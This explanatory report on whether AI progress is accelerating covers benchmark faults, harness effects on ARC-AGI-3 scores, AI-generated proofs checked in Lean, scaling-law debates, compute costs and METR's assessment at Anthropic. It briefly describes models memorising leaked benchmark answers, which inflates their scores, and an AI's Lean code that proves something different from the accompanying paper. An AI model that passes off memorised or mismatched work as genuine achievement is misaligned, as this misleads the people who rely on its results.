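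Developers shorten the time it takes to solve a benchmark by training models on similar tasks. The resulting skill may be real, but the training raises the benchmark score faster than it improves ability on other tasks. A quickly solved benchmark therefore shows that models improved quickly on one kind of task. Only comparable scores from between the benchmark's release and the time it was solved can show whether that improvement accelerated.

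### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath has intermediate scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5 Pro 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. OpenAI's table of results on the corrected set, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%. Log odds allow a rough comparison of the steps between these scores.

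| Date | Model | Score | Log odds | Rise per month | Rise per month if faults capped the old set at 58% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | 5% | −2.9 | | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

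The published FrontierMath scores appear to rise sharply in the spring of 2026, which is also when the problem set changed. In June, Epoch released a second version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

The last column assumes that 42% of the old Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right, which would raise GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to 66% (38/58) of the sound problems. On that assumption, most of the spring take-off disappears. This is close to a worst case, because the 42% also covers the easier tiers and some of the errors may have been harmless. The true figures probably lie between the two columns. Progress still speeds up over the summer, but that depends on about four problems that Astra solved and Fable 5 did not. FrontierMath shows very fast progress, and the results fit a steady pace almost as well as an accelerating one.

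Skeptics have also worried that OpenAI's models may have learned answers to FrontierMath problems, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the older Tier 4 set, with their solutions. If so, the models should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the others. With so few problems, the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the skeptics' concern.

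### Faulty and leaked coding tasks

Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a bug in real software and automatic tests check the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

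These two faults distort the trend in opposite directions. The audit implies that at least 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so even an excellent programmer who hadn't seen the original repairs might score no higher than about 84%. A skeptic could mistake that ceiling for a plateau in ability. But a model that remembers the original repair can reproduce details the faulty tests require and outscore a better model that has never seen the problem, so scores near the top may reflect memory more than skill.

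In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. The tasks in newer benchmarks still need to be inspected.

### The software around the model

A model plays a game through a program called a harness, which shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condense long conversations.

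Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The software mattered more than how long the model reasoned, since Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like gain is therefore 55 points, and the other 37 points come from the change of harness. OpenAI already knew how large this effect could be. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, reported that retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation had tripled its scores.

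Which harness is better depends on the question. The Provider Adapter better shows what a customer can get from Astra. It is also arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember why they made their last move. The Standard harness is better for measuring the pace of progress because ARC Prize has used it on other developers' models. Software improvements can also count as progress, but only if the older models are retested with the improved software.

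Even the lower figure is a large advance in six months, and ARC Prize calls Astra a step change. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the benchmark's designers, who had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that success in them carries over to more open-ended situations.

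### Open problems in mathematics

All these benchmarks have existing answers, even if they are kept private, whereas an open mathematical problem has no known answer for a model to memorise. Epoch has a fixed set of open problems, selected from those posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, a software vendor's blog post, describes Astra's progress on this set as "a small but real gain". That is far from 98%, so doing well on very hard problems with known answers doesn't guarantee success on problems that people haven't solved. A fixed set also records failures, which company announcements tend to leave out.

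OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system produced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

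About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem together and had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. People steered the search by moving agents over from other problems, giving them an earlier result on a related set of equations, and passing the best ideas from one group to another.

Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, though Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the related equations. OpenAI says it did not look at their work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. It adds that the proofs differ significantly.

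### What a computer check establishes

Few people can follow proofs of this size, so most of the confidence in them comes from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs with every step made explicit. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the steps against basic axioms. The kernel contains no AI, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

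A successful check shows that the code proves the statement at its head, but not that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a proof of this that relied on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for it in Lean. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead.

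They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They conclude that the code doesn't verify the paper, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen himself thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, so the theorem is better supported than the paper's proof of it.

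### How much outsiders had confirmed by December 2026

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, says that around 45% came with some Lean code. According to a passage from the post reproduced by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account, 290 theorems had code, but in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code appears to prove only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed that it proved more.

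That leaves about 250 results, roughly a third of the release, whose code at least states the main theorem. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run the further tests that AI-written code needs. The figure of 722 is therefore a count of claims, and plotting it as a count of discoveries would be a mistake.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which OpenAI released for mathematicians to study. The conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in all directions. Another was an algorithm that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow certain computations must be. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the outside group due to check the algorithm includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis.

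The last of the three concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics and is the subject of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's model had proved the first half of the problem, that the theory is mathematically consistent. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied after checking that the Lean code matched the question. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the 1,147-page written proof had not been published, and that the committee did not claim to understand it fully.

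Anthropic has the best-confirmed result. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that determines how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean long. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it a day later.

Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false result, assuming standard set theory is sound. This is much stronger evidence than a company's word or a benchmark score.

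Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of early December, the institute had not decided whether to award the prize for work that relied so heavily on AI.

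Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a second Navier–Stokes proof on 20 November, this time for the equations with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that a numerical certificate the proof depends on was still unreleased.

So at least one famous problem has been solved beyond reasonable doubt, and probably more. Optimists can fairly say that nothing comparable had happened a year earlier. But open problems differ in difficulty, and the number solved depends on how many a company tries and how much compute it uses. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the proof builds on a very complicated programme from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and that ten people like Balaban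 would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI supplied skilled labour that the field had lacked, which is valuable but doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. He guesses that the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is "pretty far off".

### Whether mathematics is a special case

Skeptics answer that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of being right. Among 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99%, and an automatic checker will find it. Without a checker, someone would have to pick out about ten good proofs from nearly 10,000 bad ones. The same checker can score attempts during reinforcement learning. Few other kinds of work have a similar checker, so Patel's comparison between mathematics and AI research is open to doubt.

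The argument is strong, but it doesn't fully explain the Navier–Stokes result. According to OpenAI, the agents found the proof first, and Astra then spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean. The agents must therefore have judged a long argument promising and roughly correct before any complete formal check existed. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by Lean experts who are wary of the rush to use AI for it, also describes AI as remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally".

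It remains uncertain how good it is at informal proofs. OpenAI's October release included roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, and by 12 November three of them had been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it counts only errors found in the first five weeks, and few people had the time or specialist knowledge to read the papers.

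## Counting what each step of progress costs

About 10,000 copies of a model worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof for up to 88 hours, or as much as a century of running time in total. Test scores don't reflect how much computing a result took. Optimists usually plot progress against time, which makes it look fast and smooth. Skeptics such as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord plot it against the resources developers use, and find that each step takes far more than the last. Both sides cite the same research on scaling laws.

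### The formula that both sides cite

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 to about 1 in 20.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured their loss. When they split each compute budget well between the size of the model and the length of training, the results followed a simple formula:

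L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Increasing the compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, since 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20.

| Compute multiplied by | 2 | 10 | 70 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls by | 3% | 11% | 19% | 29% | 50% |

The formula held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off, although they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Nobody has derived the formula from first principles, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating such laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems. The formula relates loss to compute rather than to time, so the pace of progress depends on how quickly people add compute.

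Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revised the earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times as much text. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable values) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

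Their formula for the loss has three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. If E were 1.7 and a model's loss were 2.0, no amount of compute could halve that loss, but more compute could still remove most of the 0.3 above E.

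### Why small falls in loss can matter

GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By Kaplan's formula, each step should have lowered the loss by only 19%, yet people who used these models noticed a large improvement each time.

Averaging the loss over all tokens hides such improvements. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a problem that requires a valuable skill. A model without the skill assigns the right answer a probability of 1%, and a model with the skill assigns it 90%. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045, which is about 0.15% of a loss of 3.

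Optimists infer that smooth progress on the loss will keep bringing new abilities, and they see no sign of a limit. The prediction of smooth progress has a good record, but we can't tell from the loss which abilities will come next or how much compute they will need. Because the exponent is small, a new model can also seem hardly better than the last, as in the late-2024 reports of a slowdown in pre-training, even though the scaling law still holds.

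*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) adds that the compute in these formulas is an abstract count of the model's work. The cost of that work to a developer depends on chips and software, which both keep getting more efficient. In Lu's view, this is why scaling can stay worthwhile despite diminishing returns.

### Ord's case that the returns are poor

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord rearranges the formula. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. Computer scientists seldom call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow faster than the cube of what it delivers. Kaplan's charts look encouraging because both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit the line, so a fall from the top of a chart to the bottom may be only a halving of the loss. Ord said on the podcast of 80,000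 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that developers had already scaled up by a factor of a million, and that after one or two more increases of that size "probably it's game over".

His arithmetic is right, but "poor" depends partly on the scale. Ten times the compute lowers a loss of 3 to 2.67, which raises the typical probability of the right token, another measure of accuracy, from 5.0% to 6.9%, a gain of nearly two-fifths. The choice between these measures is as arbitrary as the choices of axis that Lewis criticised. The cost does have a natural unit, since ten times the compute means paying for ten times as many chips, or for the same chips for ten times as long.

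Ord does not claim that scaling was a mistake. He explains that Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, were impressed by the laws because a large company could afford thousands of times as much compute as the biggest experiment of the day had used, and the result might be worth the price. He also allows that financial returns may grow much faster than accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

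Developers of reasoning models can also spend compute on reinforcement learning or on inference, which means running the finished model. A reasoning model that writes more before it answers uses more inference compute. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its users, but inference adds a cost with every use.

Ord compared scaling inference with scaling reinforcement learning, using two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out the numbers. On a mathematics competition, 100 times the inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, whereas 100 times the reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In log odds, the second gain is half the first, so matching the first would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.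 Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which means that much of its benefit requires spending more on each answer.

Epoch AI agrees with much of this but distrusts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. In small-scale experiments, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000 to 100, so his estimate could be far too high for recent models even if he made no mistake.

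Ord's other calculation, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), concerns METR's time horizon. It divides the cost of running a model on a task by the time a person would need for it. The resulting hourly rate can be compared with a human engineer's, which METR put at about $120. At their most economical task lengths, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and o3 cost $40. At the longest tasks each could manage, the rates rose to $13 and $350.

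Costs can rise steeply with task length. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 a task. A task 2.7 times as long was therefore about 25 times as expensive. If half the attempts at the longer tasks fail, each success costs about $480, twice the human price, even if checking the results costs nothing.

These figures describe models from 2025. Ord warns that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, so the true costs may be several times lower. He found a weak but clear tendency for models with longer horizons to cost more per hour. If this continues, METR's chart will increasingly show what is possible regardless of cost, and Ord expects everyday use to fall further behind it.

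### The same ability gets cheaper quickly

The best reply to Ord on inference is that high prices don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

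Developers cut costs by training small models to imitate the output of large ones (a technique called distillation), shortening the models' reasoning, writing software that runs models more efficiently, and buying better chips. Costs may seem to fall faster than they do, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in use.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI has reported prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. But it now thinks its older price data are poor evidence, because they leave out reasoning models and could be distorted by training aimed at the benchmarks. Competition may explain part of the largest declines, according to *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, since free models can force other developers to cut their prices. Prices of openly licensed models fell more slowly.

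Prices can fall this quickly for old abilities while the newest ones keep getting more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on benchmarks had required more expensive models.

Whether this slows progress in affordable AI depends on how the starting price changes. Suppose a new ability first costs ten times what a buyer will pay, and prices fall tenfold a year, so the buyer gets it a year late. If every new ability starts at ten times the acceptable price, the buyer is always one year behind, and affordable AI improves as fast as the frontier. If each year's new abilities start at a higher price than the last, the delay grows. When starting prices rise by a factor g each year and the price of each ability then falls by a factor r each year, affordable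 AI improves at 1/(1 + ln g/ln r) times the speed of the frontier. With a yearly doubling and a sevenfold yearly fall, that is about three-quarters of the frontier's speed. Epoch AI's reply therefore answers the claim that high costs persist, but Ord would still be right about a widening gap if starting prices keep rising relative to what the work is worth.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI tracks most of the relevant quantities, some of them in its *Data Insights*. The yearly factors below are either Epoch AI's own figures or calculated from its doubling times.

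| Input | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 times (4 to 6) |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| World AI computing capacity | Year to November 2026 | 2.6 times |
| Capacity to run AI agents on those chips | Year to November 2026 | 4.6 times |

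Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Spending has grown more slowly because the price of compute has usually fallen by about 30% a year, according to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). At that rate, buying five times as much compute a year later costs 3.5 times as much.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ord uses Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about 3 times a year, but other estimates go as high as 60 times, largely because they measure different things. The low estimates come mostly from pre-training, where researchers measure how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same loss. The high ones are based on reaching the same benchmark score, so they also count gains from reinforcement learning, better data and distillation. They also tend to compare the first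 model to reach a score with the later model that matches it using the least compute. The first developer didn't know how little compute would be enough, while later ones can copy a working method and train on a stronger model's answers. This reduces the compute needed to match an existing model, but it doesn't advance the frontier by the same factor.

The estimated rate of algorithmic improvement affects how much of AI progress is credited to algorithms and how much to compute. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and compute grows 5-fold, their combined effect grows 15-fold, and compute accounts for ln 5/ln 15, or 59%, of that growth. If algorithms improve 60-fold instead, compute accounts for only 28%, which would mean that researchers' ideas matter far more than their employers' budgets.

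GPT-5 provides some evidence for the ideas. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, 2025), yet scored about 12 points higher on the ECI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pre-training, because GPT-5 reasons before it answers and so uses more compute per query.

### Whether bought progress counts as acceleration

If a developer progresses faster because it has quadrupled its budget, that still counts as acceleration. But exponential growth in spending is not itself acceleration, since multiplying inputs at a steady rate can produce steady progress. The ECI appears to have risen at a steady rate from the end of 2024 to the autumn of 2026.

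Faster growth in training compute doesn't seem to explain why the index began rising faster in 2024. If training compute grew about fivefold a year both before and after the change, each tenfold increase came with a gain of about 12 index points before it and 22 after. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, users paid for part of it through more expensive answers, a cost that statistics on training compute leave out.

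The skeptics' argument about rising compute works better as an argument about the future. If each year of steady progress requires five times as much compute as the year before, that progress can continue only as long as compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Garicano and Imas can therefore emphasize the rising compute requirements without denying that progress is accelerating.

A fairer test of the current pace would fix the budget, for example at one dollar per task, and record the best result it could buy each year. If those results improved at an increasing rate, higher spending per task could not be the reason. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a range too wide to show whether the decline has sped up.

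### What could end the growth

Training compute has been growing about twice as fast as the world's supply of AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have outpaced the supply by taking a larger share of it, which can't go on for long. At these rates, a training run that occupied 5% of the world's AI chips would need all of them in under five years. Developers have also made training runs longer, but *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, by Epoch AI, treats one year as a soft upper limit. Once developers can no longer do either, training compute can grow only as fast as chip production and chip efficiency allow. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

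#### Power and memory

AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the consumption of New York state. One Anthropic site in New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. In posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI predicts that no site will be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but expects the largest sites to return to their earlier growth trend by early 2028.

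Memory chips limit inference more than training. The hardware has to keep a record of everything an agent has read and written so far, so long tasks can fill the memory before they use up the computing power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an October estimate that memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. Epoch AI expects a shortage soon if demand keeps growing as it has. Frontier models would then become more expensive to use, while small models would catch up with what frontier models can do now.

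#### Text to train on

Chinchilla's recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If all of that had gone into pre-training, the recipe would have required about 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens. Two more years of fivefold annual growth in compute would raise the text requirement to 200 trillion tokens. Longterm Wiki reports a projection by Epoch AI that developers will exhaust the supply of text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning reduces the dependence on text, but it works best on tasks whose answers can be checked.

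#### Money

AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or find other investors. If chip sales keep growing 2.5 times a year and prices fall 30% a year, spending has to grow 1.75 times a year, from $1 trillion to about $3 trillion in two years. If prices stop falling, it has to reach $6 trillion. Todd reported in the spring of 2026 that the cost of renting chips had risen 30% in four months. Higher rents suggest strong demand for AI, but they also make further progress more expensive.

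Optimists respond to rising costs by pointing to revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both triple every year, and presents this as a cycle in which more compute makes better models, which earn the money for more compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord accepts the numbers but doubts that compute caused the revenue. He finds it more likely that rising revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. If so, revenue can still pay for growth, but a company can't count on ten times the compute bringing ten times the sales.

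#### Deliberate pauses

Governments or the developers themselves could also stop the growth on purpose, as Amodei's proposed speed limits would. A temporary pause in training would delay progress by less than the length of the pause if chip deliveries continued. World computing capacity grows about 1.6-fold every six months, so a developer that kept its share could resume with much more compute than it had before. A lasting cap on the size of training runs would remove the contribution of larger runs, and progress would then depend on better algorithms and more inference.

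### Ord's forecast of a slowdown from 2027

Ord wrote in February 2026 that he expected perhaps a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched that of pre-training, and then tenfold again. He estimated that this hundredfold increase would be worth about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. After that, every further step would multiply the total cost of training. He expected the contribution of growing compute to AI progress to fall by half.

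A fall by half would not return AI to the pace of 2023, assuming that the index rises 15 points a year, that compute and algorithms contribute in proportion to the logarithms of their growth, and that only compute's contribution falls.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute's share of progress | Index points a year if that share halves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 59% | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 41% | 11.9 |
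| 60 times | 28% | 12.9 |

Even the lowest result is above the rate before the bend, 8.3 points a year. But the calculation may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. If they get less compute, algorithms may improve more slowly too.

The best reply to Ord combines Epoch AI's two objections, that the cost of a given ability falls severalfold each year and that his estimate for reinforcement learning relies on early charts from a method developers have since improved. Ord grants that new ways of using compute may also keep arriving as the old ones run out, much as Kurzweil described, but he doesn't think anyone can rely on them arriving in time.

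The index's rise did not slow in 2026, but this is only slight evidence against Ord, because he had forecast little slowing for that year. Data from 2027 and 2028 will test his forecast better. If compute growth weakens and the index still climbs 15 points a year, algorithms or some new method must be making up for the slower compute growth.

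## Finding out whether AI speeds up its own development

If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress could stay fast even when compute grows more slowly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is happening, because developers hold the relevant data, such as the scores of unreleased models and records of what their researchers do. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR eleven weeks of access to such data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. The evidence for the faster pace is fairly good, but the claim about AI's share depends heavily on METR's judgment, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that would let anyone else check it.

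### Acceleration and uplift

METR's main figure compares Anthropic's current pace of progress with its pace in an earlier period, which is acceleration in the sense used so far. Other figures, including one Anthropic gave in August, compare the current pace with what it would be if the staff had no AI. Researchers usually call this uplift.

Acceleration and uplift can differ widely. A company that starts hiring much faster may double its pace without any help from AI, in which case acceleration is 2 and uplift is 1. If research problems get harder every year, AI might have to double the speed of research just to keep progress steady, in which case uplift is 2 but progress doesn't accelerate.

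METR's staff had expected something closer to the case without acceleration. They reasoned that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text). Their reasoning is close to Naam's argument. Their expectation also makes the result more credible, since METR was not looking to confirm something it already believed.

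### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

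Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, measures of how efficient the training methods had become, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, though not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information.

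Anthropic's staff gave METR access and also helped with the assessment. Two employees, who METR believes are the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration, met frequently with its team, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Their help probably improved the assessment, because an outsider could easily misread a company's internal records. But it also means that METR's understanding of the evidence depended partly on the people it was assessing.

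### The result on Anthropic's index

METR measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The overall judgment is slightly higher and much less certain. The METR staff on the project disagreed among themselves, but most think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval allows only for noise in the scores under one method of analysis. It doesn't allow for the possibility that the index measures ability poorly, or that a different analysis would have been better.

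Unreleased models account for part of the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which Anthropic finished training between July and October and which METR knew only as Models 2, 3 and 4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document on testing and safety that accompanied the model. METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models.

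Using internal models is reasonable because they show what a developer can do now rather than a few months ago. But a chart that mixes released and unreleased models is fair only if it dates them all in the same way. Suppose the older models are dated to their release, while the newest is dated to the end of its training, two months before its release. Progress that took 14 months from release to release would then seem to have taken 12, and a true 1.6-fold acceleration would look like 1.9-fold.

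### Step one of the attribution: compute

To find out how much of the acceleration came from AI, METR had to consider other possible causes. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but it was already growing before October 2025, so it could have caused an acceleration only if its growth sped up.

In the earlier case, compute grows fivefold a year and supplies 59% of the progress. For compute alone to raise the total pace from 1 to 1.9, its contribution would have to rise from 0.59 to 1.49, or to about 2.5 times as much. Because progress depends on the logarithm of compute, training compute would have to grow by a factor of roughly 5^2.5 a year, which is nearly 60-fold. If compute's initial share of progress was smaller, compute would have to grow even faster.

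METR had data on training compute in many areas of Anthropic's work, and it is confident that faster scaling of compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth near 60-fold would be hard to miss in such data. This is the strongest step in the argument, though outsiders can't see the figures.

The finding leaves room for a single large step, such as one unusually big model.

### Step two: other causes in late 2025

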